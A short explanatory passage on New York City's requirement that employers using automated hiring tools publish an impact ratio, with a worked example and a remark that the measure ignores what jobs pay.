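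New York City goes further by requiring employers who screen candidates with automated hiring tools to publish a specific measure. This is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The city sets no minimum ratio. The ratio would also miss the job site's problem, because it is based only on how many people a tool selects, not on what the jobs pay.
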